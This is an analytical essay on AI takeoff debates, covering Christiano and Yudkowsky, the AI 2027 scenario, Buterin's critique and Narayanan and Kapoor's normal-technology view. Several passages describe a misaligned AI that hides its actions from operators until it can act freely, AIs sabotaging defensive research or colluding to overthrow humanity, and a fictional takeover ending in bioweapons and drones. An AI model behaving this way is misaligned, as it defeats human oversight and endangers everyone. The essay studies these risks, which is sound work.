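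A failure would have few precedents. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a study for AI Impacts, looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, may be one, because output had probably not doubled in the previous 24,000 years, but records from so long ago are sparse.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, went through *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage in September 2021 and then debated it with its author. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he readily accepts that weaker versions will come first but denies that they must have a large effect. The Wright brothers built earlier prototypes, but these were not aeroplanes that flew a fifth as fast as the one that worked. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year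 before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Yudkowsky's main example is the chimpanzee, which has nearly all the brain machinery of a human but far less than a tenth of the effect on the planet. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or design tools, so a small change could bring a large gain in those abilities. He expects AI developers to find such gains early because they work directly on making their systems useful. Yudkowsky replies that the human brain at least proves that designs of this kind exist, and that developers might come across one before weaker systems have had time to spread through the economy.

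He also thinks a small improvement in capability can completely change what an AI has reason to do. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of its actions from its operators will behave well, because they would catch it otherwise. One that can hide everything may misbehave at once, and the weaker system's behaviour would have given people no warning.

Even useful AI systems might leave output unchanged, because laws and bureaucracy limit their use. Yudkowsky points out that countries could already grow much faster by allowing more housing and immigration, but choose not to. Laws that forbid building a house will also forbid an AI from building one. A system that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time when approval and manufacturing take months. He therefore expects world output to stay on its usual trend until an AI powerful enough to ignore the rules ends it.

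Yudkowsky has considered whether the world will adapt and predicts that it mostly won't, which is different from making the fixed-background assumption.

Yudkowsky cites Covid as part of his evidence. Christiano had written that incredibly powerful AI would emerge when "probably everyone is already freaking out". Yudkowsky asked whether people would react as they did to Covid, when the American drug regulator kept to its leisurely pace and rich countries, once they had most of their own doses, did not rush to build more vaccine factories. He added that he was commenting on how the essay imagined people behaving, not arguing about the speed of takeoff itself.

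The pandemic supports Yudkowsky only in part. The institutions he had in mind adapted slowly, but individuals adapted quickly, and many stayed at home without waiting for an order. If AI follows the same pattern, defences that a person or company can adopt alone will improve much sooner than those that need a regulator's approval or a new factory.

In the debate, Christiano said he expected AI to overtake human researchers through a series of accelerations. AI would at some point double the speed of the whole field of AI research, double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a human gatekeeper, such as a journal editor, held up the process. Christiano replied that he was talking about the speed of the entire system, including its real bottlenecks. He conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use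 AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds. In that case, slow institutions could make a takeoff more sudden as well as delay it.

A gradual takeoff would not necessarily be safer. Alexander quotes a commenter, Raemon, who found Christiano's gradual scenario potentially more frightening than Yudkowsky's, because nobody in it can plan one decisive protective act and assume the situation will be the same when the time comes to carry it out. Less capable systems might also do catastrophic damage before the most capable ones exist.

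### Powerful AI in a familiar world

AI advanced a long way between the debate and 2025, but world output was still growing at an ordinary rate. Widely available language models could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, at gold-medal standard. Critics of Christiano argued that few people in 2021 would have expected such models to have so little economic effect. Investment in AI had grown enormously, but much of it was made in the hope of future revenue.

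Yudkowsky and Christiano also bet on the Olympiad. According to Alexander, it was the one factual question they could find to disagree on, and Yudkowsky thought an AI victory only a little more likely than Christiano did. The models' success is therefore slight evidence for Yudkowsky's general view. The gap between the models' mathematical ability and their economic effect is more informative, because Christiano had expected usefulness and effect to rise together.

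Short timelines are a further difficulty for this view. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, a slow takeoff would probably require world output to double between 2025 and 2028 and again in 2029. So if such AI is only a few years away, takeoff will probably be fast by Christiano's test, unless growth rises abruptly very soon. In a fast takeoff, the most powerful systems may arrive in a world much like today's.

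Christiano's defenders can answer that takeoff in his sense has not begun. His claim was about the last few years before incredibly powerful AI, so today's ordinary growth does not contradict him if those years are still far off. This is a fair answer, but it means we can learn little from his test until such AI is close.

World output is also a poor measure of whether defences are improving. A bank can use AI to find and repair weaknesses in its software without visibly affecting the world economy, and a rival laboratory can be three months behind the leader while most offices work as they always have. Defences could therefore be very different by the time powerful AI arrives, even if shops, schools and growth rates have barely changed.

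### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the following five years. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops superhuman AI in 2027 while racing a Chinese company, DeepCent. The story has two endings. In one, the United States slows down so that people can understand how the leading system thinks, the American projects merge, and by 2030 life is close to utopian, at least from an American point of view. In the other, the race continues. OpenBrain thinks it has made its AI trustworthy, but the AI is *misaligned*, meaning that its goals conflict with those of the people who built it. A system called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons, which spread silently until a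 chemical spray triggers them, and drones kill the survivors. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said in a footnote that they did not expect events to move quite so fast, but whether the ending makes sense does not depend on whether their dates are right.

### Buterin's critique

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (10 July 2025) focuses on the scenario's ending. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects superhuman AI later than 2027 but sets that disagreement aside. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's abilities stay "in roughly the same place". The scenario itself includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and the technology to copy a human mind into a computer. He argues that a civilisation with such medicine should be harder to infect than ours. He also argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields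 with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit filters and sensors in buildings by then.

Buterin begins with disease. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps can clean indoor air. Automatic tests could tell people within hours that they are infected, and other sensors could find unfamiliar viruses in the environment, which standard PCR tests cannot do because they look for known genetic sequences. Better treatments could strengthen the immune system. For illustration, he supposes that cleaner air cuts transmission by a factor of four, immediate quarantine by three and stronger immunity by one and a half. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, within his estimate of a 10- to 20-fold reduction.

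He concludes that no existing airborne disease could then spread, not even measles. For measles, this holds only in the upper part of his range. In a population without immunity, one person with measles is usually said to infect 12 to 18 others. Dividing by 18 brings that number to one or below, so an outbreak dies out, but dividing by ten leaves 1.2 to 1.8, so it keeps growing. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the measures do not overlap, but someone quarantined at home gains nothing from clean air at the office. And an AI designing a weapon would try to make it spread more easily than measles.

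Buterin argues that defences could deter such an attack even if they couldn't guarantee people's safety, because an AI already in a strong position might not attack if there were a high chance of even partial failure. His measures do not cover tiny killer drones or "mirror life", organisms made of mirror-image molecules that our immune systems might fail to recognise, though he doubts that either could kill everyone as suddenly as the scenario's weapons do. Yudkowsky's argument about concealment assumes similar caution but is less reassuring, because a cautious AI can also wait until it is stronger.

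Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about software security than most experts, many of whom think attackers will always find some flaw. He expects defenders to win eventually because a developer can use the same AI as an attacker, and can use it first. Before releasing a program, the developer can have AI agents search it for bugs or prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. An attacker with exclusive access to such agents would do great damage for a time, but once everybody has them, there should be few bugs left in critical systems. Some flaws would remain where people cannot state precisely what they want a program to do, and in unimportant software that nobody pays to secure.

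His evidence for the trend is weak. He relies on a chart of bugs per thousand lines of code, which is based on a survey by an AI research tool and assumes the best security practices throughout. Most organisations do not follow them, and the cyber record of 2026 is a better test of what happens when attackers and defenders both have capable AI. His argument from the scenario's own assumptions is stronger. *AI 2027* imagines 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they could not write secure code, he says, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as *AI 2027* claims.

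Defences are useless if an AI persuades people that they don't need any. Buterin wants people to have AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them, so that anyone facing an extremely persuasive AI has help from one that is only slightly less capable. An early example is a Taiwanese app that checks messages on the user's phone for suspicious links and rumours. He doubts that everyone could have good protection in time, but thinks it might be enough to protect the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions. A more fragmented internet would also help, because no single source could reach everybody.

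The defences as a whole depend on three preconditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack every other country's or city's defences at once.
- Consensus-1 does not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

Buterin thinks the first condition could go either way, depending on whether governments buy their security systems from one supplier or develop their own. He offers his arguments about software and persuasion as reasons to think the other two are achievable.

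### Who builds the defences

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong the next day and replied that he sees no contradiction in the scenario. Its medicine and engineering advance quickly, but almost all the developers are AIs that belong to OpenBrain or DeepCent and work towards misaligned goals. He imagines the leading companies buying, absorbing or crushing their competitors during 2028. If the two remaining powers then make a deal, they can shut out the rest of the world.

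In Kokotajlo's account, the rest of the world changes enormously, and the attacker controls the changes. This answers the charge that AI 2027 assumes the rest of the world stays the same. But Kokotajlo admits that he is adding detail the race ending does not spell out, so Buterin had good reason to ask what had happened to the other companies and governments.

Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly superintelligence backed by a technology company could prepare defences against any particular attack, but he doubts that one would exist in time. He fears that trustworthy AIs six months behind a misaligned one would lose, perhaps because the misaligned AI thought of a strategy they had missed or sabotaged their work. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of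 making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months.

Tom Davidson, who also studies AI takeoff, replied in the same discussion that a six-month lag seems fine when it takes years to build physical infrastructure and take over the world. A hypothetical example shows why they can disagree about a six-month lag. If AI capability doubles every month, a rival six months behind has one sixty-fourth of the leader's capability. If it doubles once a year, the rival has about 70 per cent. If the leader needs three years to build robots and weapons, a rival who starts six months late still has two and a half years to prepare.

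The scenario's dates support Davidson, since about three years pass between superhuman AI and the final attack. His answer is weaker for hacking and persuasion, which need no new factories. The leader could use them early to stop rivals from building anything.

Kokotajlo also distinguishes surviving a sudden strike, which he accepts good defences might make possible, from winning a war. He argues that even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built by the combined industries of the United States and China. He suspects that real events would be messier than the quick massacre in the scenario, but still thinks humanity would probably lose.

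### Sabotage and collusion

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, made a related objection. In the scenario, AI would have to produce all the defensive technology, and the best AIs are allied with one another. If a defence threatened their plans, these AIs could fail to develop it or deliver a poor version. He doubts that more companies would solve this, because even hundreds would train their systems with similar methods on similar data, and the systems might turn out alike.

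Davidson wondered whether the AIs could get away with holding back ideas for defensive projects. He suggested that OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for the fifty most promising projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the staff would have some evidence of sabotage and could train the AI not to hold back. He admitted that the company probably wouldn't go to that much effort.

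Kokotajlo thought the evidence would be too ambiguous. He compared OpenBrain's staff to the public today, who might want OpenAI to do more to prevent a dangerous concentration of power. If OpenAI does only a little, or does something only loosely related, people cannot agree whether it is acting in bad faith or just has a different opinion. An AI could similarly fund many impressive defences and neglect the few that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, objected that a company has far more power over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI. He had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried junior employees.

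Finnveden was more pessimistic about rival AIs. He argued that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why they would not make a deal with people instead. He argued that a single AI could expose the others in return for a reward, and that people can offer contracts under legal systems that they intend to keep, whereas AIs plotting a coup have little reason to trust one another. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence or check that it was genuine. Finnveden thought that even if a large enough offer would prevent a takeover, people were less than 50 per cent likely to make it. Davidson accepted that AIs might pursue useful deals more competently than people do, but pointed out that a few individuals could make an offer without all of humanity agreeing to it.

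Yudkowsky, who had not read Buterin's essay, asked why nobody had already built a defensive AI to talk people out of delusions they had developed while using chatbots, if defensive AI tends to stay ahead of harmful AI. His example shows that a defence can be useful and technically possible but not exist when people first need it. It is only one example, though, and companies may invest more readily in defences that customers will pay for, such as fraud protection.

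### What each side needs

Buterin's defences require independent rivals, trustworthy AI and enough time, all at once. If any of these is missing, Kokotajlo's outcome becomes much more likely. But that outcome also requires the leading AI to be misaligned and its makers not to find out, which Buterin granted only for the sake of argument.

To count as independent rivals, companies and governments must be close behind the leader and free of its control. Several would disappear at once if the American projects merged, or if every police force and army chose to use the same AI. The measured gaps between developers show how close the rivals are now, but not whether the leader will later buy or suppress them, or whether similar training has given their systems similar faults. Buterin and Kokotajlo both worry about concentrated power. Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that it is a mistake to treat one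 dominant, well-behaved AI as the only way forward, and said he would prefer international regulation of AI development.

Trustworthy AI is the hardest of the three to establish. If every advanced system is misaligned, the competitors may conspire together instead of checking one another. Even one reliable system can check the others' work and warn its users if people can tell which one it is. Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, thought that being able to judge whether an AI is aligned would matter more for people in 2028 than building an aligned human-level system of their own. Buterin's simplest defences depend less on trustworthy AI. An air filter, for example, works without anyone trusting a superintelligence, provided that somebody has installed it and can test it.

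Whether defences can be ready in time depends on the speed of AI progress and the kind of defence. A developer can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, but refitting the world's buildings would take years without the robots that the scenario assumes. Buterin says his case becomes stronger the later superhuman AI arrives, and Kokotajlo agrees. Buterin therefore favours slowing the most dangerous work, and suggests a treaty on advanced computer hardware as the least intrusive way to do it.

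## The view that institutions set the pace

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about how much time defenders would have before a very powerful AI could act against them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor expect the world to have decades to adapt to AI, because people and organisations take that long to put a powerful technology to serious use. They make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

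*AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. It claims that AI's effects will arrive through the same slow process, and that people can keep control of AI as they have of other tools. The essay treats this as the median outcome and gives no probabilities. It also excludes military AI, which is a large omission for anyone comparing it with *AI 2027*, where a race between two countries drives the story.

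### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into stages. *Invention* produces new methods that make AI more capable, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns methods into products and applications. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use one. In an example from Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, language models are the method and an AI code editor is a product built on them. Early adopters use the editor to create simple apps, and if society adapts fully, people may come to expect software tailored to them.

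Methods in this sense correspond to capability, and the later stages to deployment. Christiano expected AI's economic effect to rise roughly in step with its capability. Narayanan and Kapoor think the two can move at very different speeds. Developers improve a product by seeing how people use it, and people use it more as it improves. This loop ran for several decades with electricity, computers and the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. They say the argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

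Tests of AI models are therefore a poor guide to their effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but that exam gives far more weight to legal knowledge than to the skills lawyers use at work. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to test because each request has a correct answer. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement, and good lawyers may disagree about how to do it, so it is much harder to test, even though automating it would change the profession far more. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people who rely on such tests consistently overestimate AI's practical impact.

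### What slows the later stages

Their first explanation is safety. In earlier work, they and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk of abuse. Most relied on regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a few hand-picked variables. Few used more complex machine learning, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

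The list is good evidence of a lag but does not establish its cause. An agency might keep an old formula because it is cheap, or because a newer method would predict only slightly better. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say the reasons need more research.

They illustrate the danger of complex models with a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American maker of medical-records software, had found the tool accurate in its own tests, but it did much worse in hospitals. The Pew Charitable Trusts report in *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* that independent researchers found it missed 67 per cent of patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for thousands who did not.

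One of the model's variables was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A doctor who does so probably suspects an infection, so the model's warnings partly reflected the judgement of the people it was supposed to warn. A later study supports this explanation, finding that the model did no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients received treatment or tests (University of Michigan, 2024, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*). Epic objected to the earlier study, saying that the researchers had not adjusted the model to their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had overlooked two published evaluations.

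The case shows why hospitals should be cautious, but it is weak evidence that they are, because many had adopted the tool before independent researchers found how badly it performed. High stakes did not slow adoption much in this case.

A second source of delay is that some skills can only be learned in real use. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving, which produces better data. That loop has taken over two decades because each round puts people on real roads at risk. Even where nobody could get hurt, developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry or even each firm, because much of what an organisation knows is in its employees' heads. Privacy rules also limit how much firms can share.

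New knowledge is even harder to get, because it may require experiments on people. Societies limit how quickly people can test drugs or economic policies, however good the ideas are. In his 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan noted that clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. Yudkowsky made nearly the same point with his example of a quickly designed vaccine.

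Laws can also slow adoption, as when the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think some of these rules may be too burdensome, but they also give examples of rules that sped up adoption. A 2000 law made electronic signatures legally valid in the United States, which helped people trust online business. The number of registered drones rose quickly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules in 2016.

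Finally, organisations have to change how they work. Factories that switched to electric motors needed new layouts and new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers. A firm can give its staff a chatbot in a day, but it may need years to work out which jobs to reorganise around it.

### Reading the adoption figures

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, many people were saying that generative AI, which produces text and images, was spreading faster than any earlier technology. One widely reported survey found that 40 per cent of American adults were using it in August 2024. Most of them used it infrequently, though, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The same researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. Both ends of that range are a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the researchers were in effect assuming that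 workers are about 25 per cent more productive while using AI.

The survey's comparison with personal computers has the same weakness. Generative AI reached 40 per cent of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, whereas PCs reached 20 per cent within three. But a PC was expensive and a chatbot can be free, and the comparison doesn't account for how many hours people spent using each. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption of generative AI may have been much slower than adoption of PCs. They give no figure for the hours early owners spent at their PCs, so this is only a possibility.

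These figures cover less than two years of use and cannot show how quickly the hours would grow. They are still a good reason not to measure use by the number of users, because someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a month counts as much as someone who works with it all day.

### People with AI as the rival

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects depend on *power*, meaning the ability to change one's environment. In their view, the single scale of intelligence often used in discussions of superintelligence, which places future AI far above people and animals, measures the wrong thing. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have given them vastly more power. To somebody from before the age of technology, we would already seem superintelligent.

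AI is one of those tools, so a future AI will have to compete with people who use AI themselves. A forecaster who compares it with an unaided person of today makes the fixed-background assumption about human ability. Human ability is part of the background B(t), and it rises because C(t) rises.

Suppose an auditor today finds 60 per cent of the errors in a company's accounts, and an AI in 2035 finds 90 per cent. An auditor in 2035 could use the same AI, also visit the warehouse to check that the stock exists, and find 95 per cent. Even though the AI alone finds more errors than an auditor does today, the company would then have a reason to keep the auditor if missing the extra errors would cost it more than the auditor's salary.

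The example works only because the auditor adds something. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess, a person paired with a program can hardly do better than follow its advice. They attribute this to speed and think few important tasks resemble chess. They argue that in many other tasks, chance limits what anybody can achieve, and people already perform close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at two such tasks, forecasting political events like elections and persuading people to act against their own interests.

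People also need AI systems that work for them. Equipping people with AI would not help in Kokotajlo's scenario, where the advanced systems are misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor try to rule this out by stopping AI from gaining that much power. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can limit what an AI is allowed to do through measures such as audits, automatic shutdowns and giving each system access only to what its task requires.

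Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to give an AI important work only after it has done less important work reliably. If a company sends a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and the robot steals them, the company will shut it down long before it gets control of a factory. This is a good answer to fears about an AI that takes its instructions too literally, but not to Yudkowsky's worry about an AI that behaves well until it can hide what it is doing. Such an AI would pass every test along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system from the inside and use other AI to detect deception, though they admit that how much this helps depends on how people design the system and how much they invest in understanding it.

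### Prediction and recommendation

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their essay as an account of AI today, a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction partly depends on people following the recommendation. They expect slow adoption to remain the norm in high-stakes uses, and add that when new uses of this kind appear, "we can and must regulate them". If governments didn't regulate them, some of the delay that the essay predicts would disappear.

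They expect market forces to be the main thing keeping people in control of AI, with regulation in support, because badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be profitable. Their main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, became the leader in safety, while Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. However, this evidence covers only four companies in one industry, and a car crash is unusually easy to blame on the car's maker.

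Proponents of this view themselves cite social media as a counterexample. The software that chooses what people see in their feeds is a kind of AI, and competition pushed companies to rely on it more. Regulators were slow to act, partly because researchers still dispute how much harm the feeds have done. A use of AI may therefore spread widely before anyone can show that the stakes are high, and the expected caution would then come too late.

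They advise governments to build *resilience*, the capacity to withstand shocks and recover from them. This includes better defences, early warning systems and a healthy free press, which they think would help whatever happens with AI. They reject *nonproliferation*, or policies that restrict who can obtain powerful AI, and so disagree with Buterin, who suggested a treaty on advanced computer hardware. They argue that such restrictions would be very hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one flaw or theft could affect everybody.

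They acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as encouraging companies to release models that anyone can download and modify, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these proposals cautiously and being ready to change course. They also don't want slow adoption for its own sake, and they ask governments to pay for worker training and open public data, both of which would speed up useful adoption.

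### What the authors said in 2026

In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with the magazine Persuasion, Narayanan still expected AI's main effects, good and bad, to take decades. He again denied being an AI sceptic and compared AI's importance to that of electricity or the industrial revolutions.

In his July keynote, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors to themselves. The 2025 essay had allowed that unlimited acceleration of AI methods might be possible, but treated it as irrelevant to the argument about slow effects. In the keynote he conceded that the framework might no longer hold if it happened, though he did not change his forecast. He said companies could achieve recursive self-improvement in the laboratory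 and still not suddenly put everyone out of work.

He argued that people confuse four developments that need not happen together: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. An AI might make its successor faster and cheaper without making it more creative, because developers can measure speed and cost automatically but nobody knows how to test creativity well. He described his ideas about the limits of AI creativity as hypotheses that needed testing.

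He went further than many enthusiasts on economic transformation. He said that current models are capable enough to bring it about, and that the remaining obstacles, such as regulation and fitting AI into existing systems, would take a couple of decades to overcome. If he is right, a country gains little by being first to a laboratory milestone.

The keynote also included measurements of reliability that the 2025 essay lacked. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If it always succeeds on the same tasks, a firm can safely give it those, but if it fails unpredictably on any task three times in ten, it is almost useless without supervision. Narayanan said that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases. His team therefore measured how consistent agents are, how well they cope with small changes,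 whether they can tell when they have failed, and how much damage their failures do. Across models that three leading companies had released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. These results, from two benchmarks, support the claim that capability can improve faster than practical usefulness, but they don't show how long the gap will last.

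Software engineering is his best current example, because programmers adopted AI unusually quickly. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering and maintaining the result. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work, and he says AI has sped up only that part. If that is correct, even instant coding would make the whole job only one and a half times as fast.

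Narayanan also described a project to test whether agents can do research that requires judgement. His team gave them problems that human researchers had worked on for months but not yet published, so the agents could not find the answers online. In one report from the project, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues found that agents did all the engineering for two such problems, but the original researchers rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay index, *At a glance*, lists an August piece on it as "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two cases can show a weakness in the agents tested, but not how soon developers will fix it.

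In the keynote, Narayanan was also more open about which parts of his view are hopes. He described a race between people using AI and AI acting alone, and said he thought people could make sure they win. He thought a world where AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be a disaster even if the systems were perfectly aligned, and said preventing it would take policy, politics and hard work.

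### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a disappointing or impressive new model should change few minds. Many readers had become interested in their essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 fell short of expectations, which Narayanan and Kapoor found strange because their argument does not depend on any one product. By the same reasoning, a record benchmark score is not evidence against their argument, though other observations would be.

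| Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly | Hospitals or courts soon hand major decisions to new general-purpose AI, and it proves reliable |
| Economic effects take decades and differ between sectors | Many sectors automate much of their work at about the same time |
| Badly controlled AI is bad business | Firms that remove human oversight keep outcompeting those that retain it |
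| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at political forecasting | AI repeatedly beats trained teams that have simple automated tools |
| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | AI succeeds in realistic trials where skilled human persuaders fail |

They proposed the forecasting and persuasion tests themselves, and named the adoption rate of new AI applications as an important measure to track. The other tests follow from their argument.

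AI's ability to persuade will be difficult to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think it enough for an AI to talk people into giving a small bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. They also admit that their predictions are not yet precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as impatience. The post *AI is not normal technology* challenges their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, but judges Narayanan and Kapoor "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Its author objects mainly to the word "normal", believing that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

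Even many years of slow adoption would not settle Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with Yudkowsky, because he also expects adoption to be slow until an AI can ignore the rules. Evidence about whether an AI can do that would have to come from the AI systems themselves, in particular from whether the controls Narayanan and Kapoor recommend still work on systems that can evade weaker ones.

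## The view that AI outruns or remakes institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor count on slow institutions to give people time to adapt. Some of their critics think AI will bypass them, because the people most eager to use it won't wait for permission. Other researchers accept that AI adoption will be gradual, but fear that institutions will then have less reason to serve people. If either group is right, today's institutions offer less protection than they seem to.

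### Adoption without permission

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It disagrees with them mainly about capability, expecting AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, along a curve that is continuous but becomes extremely steep. It also rejects the claim that highly capable AI would spread slowly.

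The AI Futures Project answers that Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, such as software for predicting sepsis or reoffending, come from the most cautious adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay a large sum, connect the tool to its records and train its staff, but a doctor can get a chatbot's opinion by typing a question. Because one chatbot can help with many kinds of work, people can adopt it without their employer's approval, or even against the employer's rules.

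The group's example of an aggressive adopter is the social network X. In July 2025 an update to its chatbot, Grok, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. The company briefly took it offline, and after it was restored millions of people went on asking it factual questions. This is good evidence that some companies will release AI with little testing and that users will forgive them, but weaker evidence about hospitals and courts, where mistakes can lead to lawsuits.

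Whether bold adopters force others to keep up depends on how much pressure they can put on their rivals. A trading firm with faster software takes profits from slower firms, which then have to copy it or lose money. A hospital that lets a chatbot choose treatments puts much less pressure on nearby hospitals. Cruise's aggressive expansion did not force other makers of self-driving cars to take the same risks.

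### The survey of doctors

The AI Futures Project writes that "76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making". The figure comes from a 2024 survey of 107 physicians by the news outlet Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for doctors, according to epocrates' *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making* (2024). The American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024) reports that only physicians who already used general-purpose language models could take part. The 76 per cent is therefore a share of those users, and it covers all such models, not just ChatGPT. If, for example, a third of all doctors used these models, the survey would imply that about a quarter of all doctors used them for clinical decisions.

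Larger surveys from the same period found much lower figures. DailyAI's *AI in the doctor's office* (2024) reports that 20 per cent of 1,006 British general practitioners said they used generative AI tools. FOX 13 News' *Americans using AI to diagnose health issues, study finds* describes a 2025 survey by the publisher Elsevier of 2,206 clinicians in 109 countries, in which fewer than one in five used AI to support clinical decisions. But the number using AI tools for any purpose had nearly doubled in a year, and most relied on general tools like ChatGPT instead of specialised medical ones. So the AI Futures Project greatly overstated how many doctors used AI this way, but was right that use was growing quickly and that much of it did not depend on hospitals buying special software.

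Using AI for advice is also different from giving it authority. In the Sermo survey, 97 per cent of respondents said they did at least some checking of the models' output. More than 60 per cent used the models to check drug interactions, and over half used them to help with diagnosis. Alexander, a doctor and co-author of the essay, describes colleagues typing in a treatment plan and asking the AI to check it for problems. The doctor still makes the decision and answers for it. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted slow adoption where mistakes have serious consequences, and doctors' use of AI for second opinions is only a partial exception.

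AI's advice can still have large effects, and the AI Futures Project is right that hours of use can miss them. Several news outlets reported in April 2025 that the American government might have used AI to calculate its new tariffs, because four popular models gave the same odd formula when asked. The government denied it. If the story were true, a single conversation would have affected world trade while adding almost nothing to the total hours of AI use.

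The essay gives other adoption figures, including a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. A footnote cites a study that found AI made programmers slower, and the group jokes that if a tool with negative value spreads this fast, a useful one will spread even faster. They may be right, but the example also shows that adoption figures alone are poor evidence of an effect.

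### Three early adopters

The AI Futures Project thinks AI could transform the world before most organisations adopt it. In its view, only adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces matters much at first. Laboratories face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so they could quickly use AI for AI research. Politicians and their staff could let AI influence policy. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies; *AI 2027* had forecast such contracts for late 2026.

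This is a serious objection to judging AI's likely effect by average adoption, because one laboratory or army might use a great deal of AI while most offices used little. Narayanan and Kapoor had also left the military out of their analysis. But a military contract does not show which decisions officers will hand over to AI. And a better AI changes little outside the laboratory until it earns money, persuades people, breaks into computers or controls machines. The group itself accepts that industry will be harder to change, especially where companies need robots and refitted factories.

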